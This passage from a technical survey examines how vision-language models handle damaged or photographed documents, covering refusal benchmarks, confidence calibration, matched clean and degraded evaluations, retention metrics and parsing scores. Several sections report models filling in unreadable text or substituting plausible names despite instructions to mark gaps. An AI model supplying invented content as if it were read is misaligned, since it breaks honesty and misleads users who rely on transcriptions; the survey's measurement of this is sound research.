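Oamen and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them toward definite answers, especially when the question is direct, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have contributed. In a separate test, the prompt told models to say clearly if something was not in the figure, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 for declining or correcting questions that the figures could not answer. The comparison is loose, because a blurred label is different from information that was never on the figure, but it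 suggests that GPT-5.2 might have admitted more often that it could not read something if the prompt had asked it to.

### Refusing incomplete exam questions

*MathDoc* (Zhou, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real damage, which is less uniform than a single gray patch. The researchers used photos of high school math exams covered in handwriting, stains and creases. From about 30,000 images, they selected 460 difficult ones containing 3,609 questions. Experts marked 673 questions as unrecognizable because something covered the core of the question or the edge of the image cut it off. The models had to transcribe the readable questions and decline the rest.

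Zhou and colleagues report recall, the share of unrecognizable questions that a model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. These are the results for multiple-choice questions, with transcription scored from 0 to 1 by similarity to the correct text:

| Model | Transcription | Refusal recall | Refusal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
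| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The best transcriber, Qwen3-VL-30B, declined the fewest unreadable questions, about one in seven. For most of the other unreadable questions, it copied fragments or supplied the missing text. The figures for DeepSeek-OCR and GPT-4o are inflated because an empty output counts as a refusal. Their low precision suggests that they also skipped many readable questions.

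Zhou and colleagues cropped 50 questions from their pages and erased increasing amounts of each to find out how much text must be missing before a model refuses to answer. Qwen3-VL-30B refused half of the questions once 20 percent of the text was gone. GLM-4.6V reached that rate at 30 percent, and two smaller models at 40 percent. A decisive word such as "largest" makes up less than 5 percent of a 150-character question, so losing it is far below the level at which even the most sensitive of these models refused half the questions.

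Cropping a page to a single question seems to affect whether a model refuses. On full pages, Qwen3-VL-30B was among the models least likely to decline, yet on single questions it was the most sensitive to missing text. In a comparison on 110 unrecognizable questions, Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly refused only two of them both on the full page and as a crop, but Zhou and colleagues report that refusals rose substantially when the models received the questions one at a time. They think isolating a question makes its gaps easier to detect. It also makes refusing simpler, because the model has no other questions to transcribe.

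### Withholding single characters

Refusing a whole question is a crude response when only two characters are missing, so *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a character-level benchmark. Its 400 test questions are about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, with the characters of the answer damaged by software.

Under the benchmark's rule, a model should copy clear characters, copy damaged ones that a person could still recognize and mark them as uncertain, and leave a space for any that nobody could recognize. In one example, damage hides the "t" and the "i" of "Beautiful", so a model that writes the full word breaks the rule even though it guessed correctly. The rule is stricter than necessary for ordinary words, where the missing letters are obvious, but it makes more sense for an ID number, where a guessed digit would look exactly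 like the others.

He and colleagues scored clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer separately. Each score is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the correct one, and m is the length of the longer text. In percent, the averages were:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
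| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Their trained 7B model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

These scores do not show how often a model left out an illegible character, because unclear characters include those it should have copied. Oddly, GPT-4o also scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones. The task includes sorting characters into categories, and models not trained to do this may have lost points for sorting rather than reading. The category labels are also imperfect because He and colleagues used VLMs, including GPT models, to judge which damaged characters were still visible.

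The researchers trained their own model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. For the first, they damaged images of words and had GPT-4o describe the results. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that accepts only text, used the descriptions to write out how to assess each character. Fine-tuning on these examples gave an overall score of 52.2.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

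Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, a weighted sum of the three similarity scores. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. This raised the overall score to 58.1. The score for unclear characters was 44.2 when only clear characters were rewarded, compared with 61.3 for the full reward.

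The trained model scored within two points of the original on three standard OCR tests, so it improved without losing much ordinary reading ability. Some of its lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning the response format and from training on receipts from a collection that also supplied test images. Still, the experiment gives some support to He and colleagues' argument that instruction examples are generally written for readable documents, so models seldom learn that leaving a gap can be the right response. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the lack of refusals on exam papers.

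### Judging the quality of a photo

Another possible safeguard is to ask the model whether the photo is good enough before asking about its content. *Q-Doc* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on 4,260 phone photos of 30 documents. Some of the photos were dark, out of focus or blurred by motion.

The models first rated each photo on a five-word scale from "excellent" to "bad". The rank correlation between these ratings and the dataset's quality annotations was 0.45 for the best model, DeepSeek-VL2, and only 0.13 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

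Next, the models had to name the damage. On photos with at most one kind of damage, GPT-4o picked the correct answer from four options 38 percent of the time and DeepSeek-VL2 41 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. GPT-4o did better at grading the severity of a single known problem on a three-level scale, with 69 percent correct, while DeepSeek-VL2 got 35 percent, which is about chance.

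Huang and colleagues also report that chain of thought helped DeepSeek-VL2 at every level. In their longer prompt, they told the model to consider sharpness, lighting and shadows, but the published rating prompt still required a single-word answer, so the model could not write out any reasoning. Its accuracy in naming several kinds of damage at once rose from 24.6 to 36.2 percent. Its ratings of overall quality improved only from 0.45 to 0.46, and its grading of single problems got slightly worse.

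Even a reliable rating would cover the whole photo. A page that is sharp except for a reflection over one table cell deserves a good rating, even if that cell contains the answer.

### Stated and internal confidence

A model can also state how confident it is in an answer. This is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, calibration became much worse under severe damage. The test used noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five strengths.

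That test could not show whether the models had any better information about their own errors, because the researchers had no access to the token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compares stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers under the same image damage, using two open models of about two billion parameters. The token probabilities reflected errors that the stated confidence did not. Larger models may behave differently.

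Token probabilities are not always informative, either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's n token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this score stayed near 0.999 on a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, so it varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The result does not concern documents, but it shows that a model's token probabilities may not provide a useful warning of an error.

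Signs of a misreading may be easier to find in the model's internal vectors than in the words it produces from them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) applies probes to these vectors to decide when a model should withhold an answer that depends on reading text. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

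## Measuring the effect with matched clean and degraded pages

Researchers measure how many errors image damage causes by giving a model clean and degraded versions of the same page and asking the same question about both. Comparing photographed receipts with clean reports wouldn't isolate the effect of damage, because the receipts might be harder to read even when sharp.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) reports both a matched and an unmatched comparison for a system that had to answer questions from documents and identify its evidence. The system scored 0.825 out of 1 on pages rendered from digital files and 0.756 on simulated scans of the same pages. Because the pages were the same, the drop measures the effect of the simulated damage alone. On real scans from a separate test set, the same system got only 17.6 percent of the answers right. Those scans were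 dirtier than the simulated ones, but the documents were also longer and more complex, so this result reflects more than damage.

### Making matched renderings

The clean and degraded versions of a page share the same content, question and correct answer. Software renders the page cleanly, damages a copy, and records the kind of damage, its strength and the random seed. The seed is the starting number for the random number generator, so anyone who has it can reproduce exactly the same noise or warp. Cheng and colleagues fixed a seed for each question, kept the dimensions of every image, and saved the results as PNG files, which add no compression damage. Du and colleagues also kept the pixel dimensions and gave all their models the same file. If the sizes differed, a service might shrink one image more than the other, and the test would partly measure the effect of shrinking.

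People should then try to answer the questions from the degraded images, as Yang and colleagues' annotators did for TableVista. How damaged the images look is a poor substitute for this check, since *VLM-RobustBench*, which covers 133 damage settings and 15 VLMs, found that visual severity only weakly predicts difficulty.

Finally, the model answers the same prompt about both images, with the same sampling settings and scoring. Researchers also need to choose how heavily to degrade the pages without looking at the result they hope to find. Du and colleagues chose the level using a separate set of calibration images. They tested the model on only the clean and fully degraded versions of these images, so their main results on restored detail could not influence the choice.

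Degradation added by software is easy to repeat but only approximates a real photo. Researchers can instead photograph the rendered page, as *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* does. They can't regenerate a photo from a random seed, so they have to keep the image file and should record the camera, distance and lighting.

### Drop, retention and worst case

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is the clean accuracy minus the degraded accuracy in percentage points. Retention is the degraded accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. A model that falls from 80 to 72 percent has a drop of 8 points and a retention of 0.90. Worst-case retention is the lowest accuracy across all tested kinds and strengths of damage, divided by the clean accuracy.

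Cheng and colleagues built their benchmark, OCR-Robust (June 2026), around versions of these measures. With A for the accuracy on clean images in percent, and A₁ to Aₙ for the accuracies under n damage conditions, they define

RCR = (1/n) × [min(A₁/A, 1) + … + min(Aₙ/A, 1)]

WCR = min(A₁, …, Aₙ) / A

CRI = ∛(A/100 × RCR × WCR)

Relative Corruption Retention (RCR) is the average retention, with any value above 1 counted as 1. Worst-Case Retention (WCR) is described above. The Corruption Robustness Index (CRI) is the cube root of the product of RCR, WCR and clean accuracy, so a low value in any of the three lowers it.

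The clean accuracy belongs in the index because a weak model can have high retention. These two models are invented:

| Model | Clean | Mild damage | Medium | Severe | RCR | WCR | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 81% | 72% | 63% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 30% | 30% | 27% | 24% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Under severe damage, the weak model answers 24 percent of the questions correctly and the strong one 63 percent, but the weak model retains a larger share of its clean-page accuracy. One likely reason is that a weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy questions about large print, which damage affects least.

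Questions that a model can answer without the image also raise retention, since damage can't affect them. GPT-5.4 answered about 17 percent of OCR-Robust's questions correctly without any image, some because the question already contained all the numbers. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on clean images, with 17 of those points from questions it can answer without the image, and damage lowers its score to 60 percent. Its retention is 0.86 overall but 0.81 on the questions that require the image.

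A change that helps users can lower retention. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to use chain of thought on charts, diagrams and tables, its clean accuracy rose from 49.4 to 76.1 percent, while its WCR fell from 0.632 to 0.594. They conclude that the prompt doesn't reliably prevent worst-case failures. But multiplying clean accuracy by WCR shows that accuracy in the worst condition rose from 31 percent with direct output to 45 percent with chain of thought. The model lost more correct answers to damage with chain of thought because it had more of them on clean pages.

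Chance also affects the two retention scores. Scores vary from run to run in both directions, but the cap in RCR removes only the rises, so a model unaffected by damage would still score slightly below 1. The effect on WCR is larger because it takes a minimum. If a model gets 231 of 330 questions right on average in every condition, with a standard deviation of four questions between runs, the lowest of 15 such scores will typically be about seven questions below the average. That gives a WCR of 0.97 even though the damage did no harm. This effect is too small to explain values around 0.6, but differences of a few hundredths between models may be due to chance.

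### What OCR-Robust tests

OCR-Robust has 812 questions, 482 about documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material and 330 about charts, geometry diagrams and tables. From the 18 kinds of damage in their pilot, Cheng and colleagues looked for a varied set that reduced accuracy, separated the models from one another, and did more harm at higher strengths. They kept five: glass blur (which distorts the page as textured glass would), motion blur, an elastic warp, simulated snow, and a color shift that moves the red, green and blue layers apart by three to five pixels. Each comes in three strengths, making 15 conditions.

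This selection is better for comparing models than for estimating how much an ordinary phone photo reduces their performance. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the pilot questions, they selected the elastic warp in 98.4 percent of them and moiré in only 2.2 percent. Glare and uneven focus are also absent from the final set.

Another weakness is that some of the losses at the highest strength may come from text that people couldn't read either. Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation because it made characters unrecognizable, but they kept glass blur, which reduced accuracy in the pilot by almost as much (44.5 percent, against 46.1 for pixelation). Their human review covered the clean questions, and they describe the damaged text as legible at the lower strengths.

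They tested 16 VLM configurations and two pipelines that transcribe first. These are four of the results for charts, diagrams and tables. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by WCR:

| System | Clean | RCR | WCR | CRI | Accuracy in worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.758 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.767 | 51% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 62% |
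| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.593 | 21% |

The pipeline in the last row is a real example of a weak model with high retention. It has the highest RCR of all 18 systems on this material but the lowest CRI. Its transcripts had probably already lost most of the charts' content, so there was little left to lose when the pages were damaged.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the highest clean score of all 18 models but falls 13 points behind Gemini-3-Flash in its worst condition. A ranking on clean pages can therefore mislead someone who works with poor ones. *Reading ≠ Seeing* draws a similar conclusion from its font recognition test. Gemini-3-Flash led on clean images with 66.7 percent but fell to 49.4 percent under blur, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46 and 53 percent in every condition. Gemini lost its lead under blur, but its score was still within Qwen's range, so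 the test doesn't show that Qwen is the safer choice.

Across all 18 systems, the average RCR was only slightly lower on charts, diagrams and tables (0.91) than on documents (0.94), but the average WCR was much lower (0.68, compared with about 0.83). So charts and tables are especially vulnerable to particular kinds of damage rather than to damage in general. The color shift was one of the main causes, and at its strongest setting several models lost over 40 percent of their clean accuracy.

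Real photos usually have several kinds of damage at once, and the combined loss often differs from the sum of the separate losses. With GPT-5.1 on documents, pixelation and snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses, while other pairs lowered it by less than the sum. Some of these differences are hard to trust because the clean score for the same model and questions was 61.6 percent in this test but 60.6 percent in the main results. Two of the ten pairs lowered the score by only 1.9 points, not much more than that 1-point difference.

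### Counting the answers that changed

Comparing a model's accuracy on clean and degraded pages shows only the net effect of the damage. If the model loses 100 correct answers and gains 90 others, its score falls by 10 questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains an extreme example from a comparison of two language models on a text-only benchmark. One model was right and the other wrong on 241 questions, but their total scores differed by only one question.

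Matched renderings make it possible to count the changes. Let b be the number of questions a model answers correctly only from the clean rendering, and c the number it answers correctly only from the degraded one. If the damage has no effect, each of the b + c changed answers is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing one by the other gives

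z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model gets right on one version of the page and wrong on the other. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as evidence of an effect, because chance alone produces a difference that large, in either direction, only about 5 percent of the time.

GPT-5.4's drop of 2.1 points from Screenshot to Photo in TableVista is a net loss of 63 answers out of 3,000. The strength of that evidence depends on how many answers changed in total. The losses and gains below are hypothetical:

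| Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Changed | Net loss | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 68 | 199 | 63 | 4.5 |
| 531 | 468 | 999 | 63 | 2.0 |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop if about 200 answers changed, but the result is borderline if about 1,000 did. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly stricter version of the test, χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), with a threshold of 3.84. The second row gives 3.85.

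When few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example in which one method solves eight tasks that a second method fails, and the second solves one that the first fails. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is 20/512, or about 0.039. The formula for z gives 2.33, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.020 and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

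The test also treats every question as independent. A model that misreads a table heading will often get several questions about that table wrong, so ten lost answers from one page are weaker evidence than ten from different pages.

### Running the clean images twice

Some differences between a clean run and a degraded run come from the model's randomness rather than the damage. Liu (2026) measured this in *Seeing vs. Counting* by sending the clean images to the model twice.

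The images were drawings rather than text documents. They showed grids of numbered points joined by lines, patterns of black and white squares, and networks of closed loops. The model had to count something in each, such as the number of routes between two points. There were 170 images and 392 combinations of image and question. Every item had 12 versions, ten degraded and two with the same clean image. Liu recorded a digital fingerprint of every file before the first request. He sent the 12 versions of each item in random order within minutes of each other, so any change in the service during the day would affect all versions about equally.

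One version was a simulated photo, which software made in this order:

1. Add perspective distortion by moving the corners inward by up to 4 percent of the side.
2. Bend the lines by up to two pixels.
3. Blur the image with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 0.8 pixels).
4. Darken it gradually across the page and add a color cast.
5. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 5.
6. Compress it as a JPEG at quality 55.

The order is realistic because a camera's lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise. Blurring afterward would smooth away much of the noise. Each step is mild; the noise in Cheng and colleagues' pilot, for example, was three to seven times as strong.

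With chain of thought, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 257 of the 392 questions correctly from the clean images and 244 when it received the identical images again. In the second run, it missed 28 questions it had previously answered correctly and corrected 15 it had missed, even though Liu had set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of the randomness. The formula gives z = 1.98, just over the usual threshold, even though both runs used the same images and settings. The exact test avoids this false positive, giving a probability of 0.066.

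On the simulated photos, the model got 246 answers right, 11 fewer (2.8 points) than on the first run with undamaged pages. It lost slightly more than that when the undamaged pages were run again, so the drop on the photos doesn't show that the damage reduced accuracy.

Testing ten kinds of damage also risks false alarms. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one result fell below the 5 percent threshold. Liu therefore used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest probabilities in a group of tests. The drop to 238 correct answers with a three-pixel warp was the only loss that passed. But a six-pixel warp left 244 correct, the same as the repeated clean run, so the three-pixel result may well be due to chance too.

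In the repeated run, about 11 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong. If GPT-5.4's answers on TableVista were equally unstable and damage added few further changes, about 330 of the 3,000 would change, and its net loss of 63 would give z = 3.5. This estimate is rough because the 11 percent comes from a different model and task, but it suggests that the camera effects did lower GPT-5.4's score. The loss would fall below the threshold only if more than about 1,030 answers had changed.

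### Scoring the reading and the answer separately

Liu's prompt told the model to transcribe each drawing before counting, for instance by listing which points were connected. A program then checked the transcription and the answer separately:

| Version | Read correctly, right answer | Read correctly, wrong answer | Misread, right answer | Misread, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 257 | 115 | 0 | 20 |
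| Clean, repeated | 244 | 118 | 0 | 30 |
| Simulated photo | 244 | 90 | 2 | 56 |
| JPEG at quality 30 | 242 | 76 | 0 | 74 |

The simulated photos raised the number of misreadings from 20 to 58, but the number of right answers barely changed. Many of the newly misread drawings must have been ones the model would have miscounted anyway, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown most of the harm to reading.

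The harm showed in the answers when the model wrote a program to do the counting, which removed most of the calculation errors. It answered 364 questions correctly from the clean images, 361 in the repeated run, and 330 from the simulated photos. With the photos, it missed 44 questions it had first answered correctly from the clean images and got 10 right that it had missed, a much larger drop than chance would explain. With documents too, damage to the numbers is probably less likely to change a model's score if the model often fails at the arithmetic.

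The separate scores also show that a larger share of the wrong answers followed a misreading when the images were damaged. On clean images, 85 percent of the wrong answers followed a correct transcription, so misreading didn't cause them. That figure fell to 62 percent for simulated photos and 51 percent for JPEG compression at quality 30. Across the ten kinds of damage, it tended to fall as the number of correct transcriptions fell, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is a useful check, because a measure meant to separate reading errors from counting errors should change when only the reading gets harder. The correlation was only 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but damage didn't detectably change that model's transcriptions or answers, so there was little change to measure.

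If the model transcribes an image correctly but answers the question wrongly, it extracted the necessary information and went wrong afterwards. If the transcription is also wrong, the misreading may still not be the cause of the wrong answer. In an earlier run on the clean drawings, 29 wrong answers came with a wrong transcription, and the model also failed all 29 questions when it received the drawing's contents as text.

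Calculating the correct answer for the drawing as the model read it can show what caused an error. If the model gave that answer, it counted correctly and the error came only from the misreading. Liu could make this check for 66 programs that contained a misread grid after JPEG compression, and 62 of them returned the exact count for the misread grid. GPT-5.4's comparison of 15.2 with 15.8 follows the same pattern.

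A transcription from a separate request is weaker evidence, because how the model reads can depend on the task. When Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed one drawing for several questions, its transcriptions agreed in only 95 of 153 cases.

Liu's results are weak evidence of how often models misread documents, because a missing line in a grid changes most counts, while most characters on a page don't affect the answer. For a document, requiring the whole transcript to be exact would be too strict, and averaging accuracy over all its characters would be too lenient.

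### Why character error rate misses decisive details

The usual score for a transcript, the character error rate (CER), is based on edit distance, the count of single-character edits that He and colleagues also used:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the length of the correct text. On a page of 2,000 characters, reading 11.8 as 15.8 adds 0.05 percentage points to the CER. Dropping "largest" and the space after it adds 0.4 points. Writing "St." for "Street" in an address takes four edits and adds 0.2 points, four times as much as the wrong digit, even though the meaning is the same.

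*When Low CER is Not Enough* examines the errors that a low character error rate (CER) can hide in an archive where names matter. The study uses 175 pages of microfilm scans, mostly of typewritten reports by government agencies, from the military dictatorship in Uruguay between 1973 and 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. The researchers ran 17 OCR systems and VLMs on their own computers, compared the transcripts with the correct text, and examined the errors by hand.

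Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had the lowest median CER, at 1.72 percent, compared with 5.74 percent for the best conventional program. But VLMs replaced the names of people and countries with those of others, and added names to lists. These errors barely affect the CER, because the wrong word often resembles the right one and the rest of the sentence is correct. In a region with no readable text, most of the VLMs produced plausible words, which differed between models, despite instructions to mark unreadable text.

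The mean CER was misleading in a different way, because a few pages on which the model failed badly raised it. For Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, the mean was 11.17 percent, more than six times the median. Without reasoning, the median was slightly higher but the mean was lower, at 9.19 percent. The mean rises sharply when a model skips half a page or repeats a phrase endlessly, but it hardly changes when the model replaces a name, an error that is much harder to notice.

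The study can't show how many of these errors the damage caused. The scans have no clean counterparts, and the replaced words were legible in most of the examples, so a model might have made the same substitutions on clean pages. The researchers also describe kinds of error rather than count them. They recommend marking important items in each document in advance, such as names, dates and identifiers, and scoring them separately.

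### A test for superlatives and single digits

Matched renderings would allow such a test for the two kinds of detail GPT-5.4 got wrong. Each image would contain a question and a table, with values chosen so that different misreadings lead to different answers. The invented depot table from earlier would work with the question "Which depot with over 1,000 parcels had the most late parcels?" The correct answer is North, with 60. A model that misses "the most" would name both North and South. A model that misreads South's 45 as 65 would answer South.

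Each page would need at least three versions: clean, with damage over the decisive word or digit, and with the same damage over an equally large area that doesn't affect the answer. Comparing the two damaged versions would separate the effect of losing the detail from the general effect of a worse image. Half the questions should ask for the fewest rather than the most, because otherwise a model that simply expects "most" would seem to have read the word.

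People would have to confirm that they can read the damaged word or digit itself, since they might guess the answer from the rest of the page. In separate requests, the model would answer the question from the image, copy the question and the relevant cells, and answer from text alone. The researchers would also run the clean images twice and record the character height after the service resizes the image.

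The formula for z gives a rough estimate of how many pages this takes. Suppose damage makes a model lose 4 percent of the answers and gain 1 percent, for a net loss of 3 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that loss at the usual threshold requires an expected z of about 2.8, which takes roughly 440 pages. Detecting a net loss of 1 percent with the same share of changed answers takes about 3,900.

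None of the benchmarks described so far tests both superlatives and digits in this way, although another may. KIE-HVQA, by He and colleagues, comes closest for digits because the damage is to the characters of the answer itself. But it scores by edit distance, so a ten-digit ID number with one wrong digit still gets 0.9 out of 1.

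## How much recent models lose on simulated and real photos

Recent models lose only a few points on average when software moderately damages a page, but more than three times as much when the page is a real photo or a compressed screenshot. These figures come from PureDocBench, the benchmark that *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduces. Each of its 1,475 pages has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, which is a photo or a screenshot that went through social media. The researchers had 58 systems, released up to September 2026, convert every version into structured text, and scored the results from 0 to 100. These are the average losses compared with clean pages:

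| Type of system | Systems | Loss on digital versions | Loss on real versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General VLMs | 26 | 1.84 | 9.30 |
| End-to-end specialists | 19 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| Pipeline specialists | 13 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| All | 58 | 3.34 | 11.61 |

The specialists are systems built to convert documents. Unlike end-to-end specialists, pipelines find the regions of a page before recognizing the text in them. If a crease or a slanted view makes a pipeline overlook a region, its recognizer never receives that region's text. That may be one reason pipelines lose the most, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

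### Results for individual models

These systems had some of the highest scores or the most unusual losses:

| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Digital minus clean | Real minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR (pipeline) | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 | −7.76 | −18.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 | −2.01 | −8.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 | −10.05 | −7.72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 | −1.59 | −6.86 |
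| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 | −0.86 | −4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 | −2.42 | −12.56 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.04 | 69.28 | 71.98 | −0.76 | +1.94 |

The benchmark does not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which are newer than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the table. The older models' scores don't reliably predict how the newer ones would do, since the effect of real photos differs by six points even between Google's two models.

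Someone who chose a system by its score on clean pages could easily choose badly for photos. TeleOCR ranks first on clean pages but eighth on real photos, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 17th to 24th. Gemini 3.6 Flash rises from sixth to first, and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 32nd to fifth.

All but two of the 58 systems lost more on the real versions than on the digital ones. One exception, Claude Opus 5, had the largest digital loss of any system. Without it, the average digital loss for general VLMs would be 1.51 points instead of 1.84. Its score fell by 16.0 points for running text and 11.7 for tables, but only 2.5 for formulas. These scores are averages, so they do not show whether it did somewhat worse on most pages or failed completely on a few.

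The other exception is Gemini-3.1-Pro, which scored higher on real captures than on clean pages. The gain is clearest on the 180 academic pages, where it scored 80.8 on the clean versions, 80.9 on the digital ones and 89.8 on the real ones. All 52 other systems with published academic scores lost points from clean to real. Gemini-3.1-Pro's clean and digital scores are therefore unusually low, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored above 92 on both versions. Something other than legibility may have lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores there, such as the dimensions of the files or the way it formatted its output, so its gain is not evidence that photographing a page helps a model read it.

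### What real capture adds

For the digital versions, the researchers wrote ten damage recipes, including ones for an aged archive page, a bound book, a fax, a copy of a copy, heavy compression, uneven lighting and geometric distortion. They applied one recipe to each page at a single, moderate severity, so each recipe covers 147 or 148 pages.

The researchers made the real versions by photographing printed pages with phones, photographing photocopies and screens, and taking screenshots that then went through social media compression. The paper could be flat, creased or bent, the light could be dim, outdoor or from a flash, and the camera could be directly overhead or at an angle, so one photo can combine a crease, a shadow and a slanted view. When Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of damage types, the combined loss was sometimes much larger than the sum of the two separate losses.

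Fitting a very long page into one camera frame also makes the characters small, and better light or focus can't restore the missing pixels. Two annotators inspected all three versions of 492 pages that were more than twice as long as they were wide, viewing them at full resolution and zooming in where necessary. They judged 83 of the real images too hard to read for anyone to check the text reliably, while the clean and digital versions of the same pages remained readable. The lost text included emergency contacts in one image and a high-voltage warning in another.

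The researchers then recalculated the scores of 51 systems without those 83 images. Scores on the real photos rose by 2.32 points on average, about a fifth of the average loss. Those images' true share of the loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the clean scores still include the same long pages, which are likely to be difficult even when sharp. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from images that people could read. This conclusion is tentative because the annotators checked only 492 pages, all with an unusual shape. They would not have checked an ordinary page with severe motion blur or glare over one paragraph.

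The gap between 3.34 and 11.61 points depends partly on the severity set in the simulation software. A higher setting would have produced larger losses, so simulated damage won't always understate the effect of real photos by the same factor. A model's small loss on moderate simulated damage is also a poor predictor of its loss on real photos. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash lost almost the same amount on the digital versions (2.42 and 2.01 points), but GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4.5 points more than GLM-5.3-Flash on the real photos.

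### Lost characters and lost answers

None of these scores is the share of questions that a model would answer correctly, and the researchers say that parsing scores do not establish how well a model answers questions. The overall score is the average of three parts:

Overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + formula score + table score] / 3

The text edit distance is similar to the character error rate. The formula score compares the characters in the rendered formulas. The table score, TEDS, treats a table as a tree of rows and cells:

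TEDS = 1 − (cost of turning one tree into the other) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The penalty for adding or deleting a cell is 1, and the penalty for changing a cell's text is the share of its characters that differ. If the values for high unemployment from the table that GPT-5.4 misread are laid out as a header and two rows with four cells each, the table has 16 nodes (12 cells, three rows and the table itself). Reading 11.8 as 15.8 changes one character in four, so the penalty is 0.25 and the score falls by 1.6 points out of 100. Leaving out the empty top-left cell has a penalty of 1 and lowers the score by 6.3 points, though it doesn't change the answer to any question about the numbers.

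A drop in the parsing score can therefore overstate or understate the harm to a user. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives examples of errors that barely affect the score but would change an answer:

| Version | What the page says | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Revenue growth of +11% | 112% |
| Digital | 40% of the price due on hardware delivery, 20% on acceptance | 20% due on hardware delivery |
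| Real | Subscriptions from $99 to $499 a month | $39 to $99 |
| Real | A headline about a 42% increase | 43% |
| Real | "Jerusalem Artichoke / Hazelnut / Truffle" on a menu | The same dish without "Hazelnut" |

In each case, the same system had copied the clean version correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro made the first error on a figure that people could read clearly, and it also copied the real version of that page correctly. The last error could be dangerous if a guest with a nut allergy asks whether the dish is safe.

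Systems made the same kind of error on clean pages. GLM-OCR misread a total of USD 426,370.00 on a clean bill of lading as USD 420,370.00, even though it correctly copied the same amount written out in words. An error on a photographed page may therefore not be due to the photograph.

### Tables, formulas and running text

The published component scores show which kind of content suffers most from real capture. These are the average losses in points. The second row leaves out OpenOCR, a pipeline that scored zero for tables on every version and so had nothing to lose on them:

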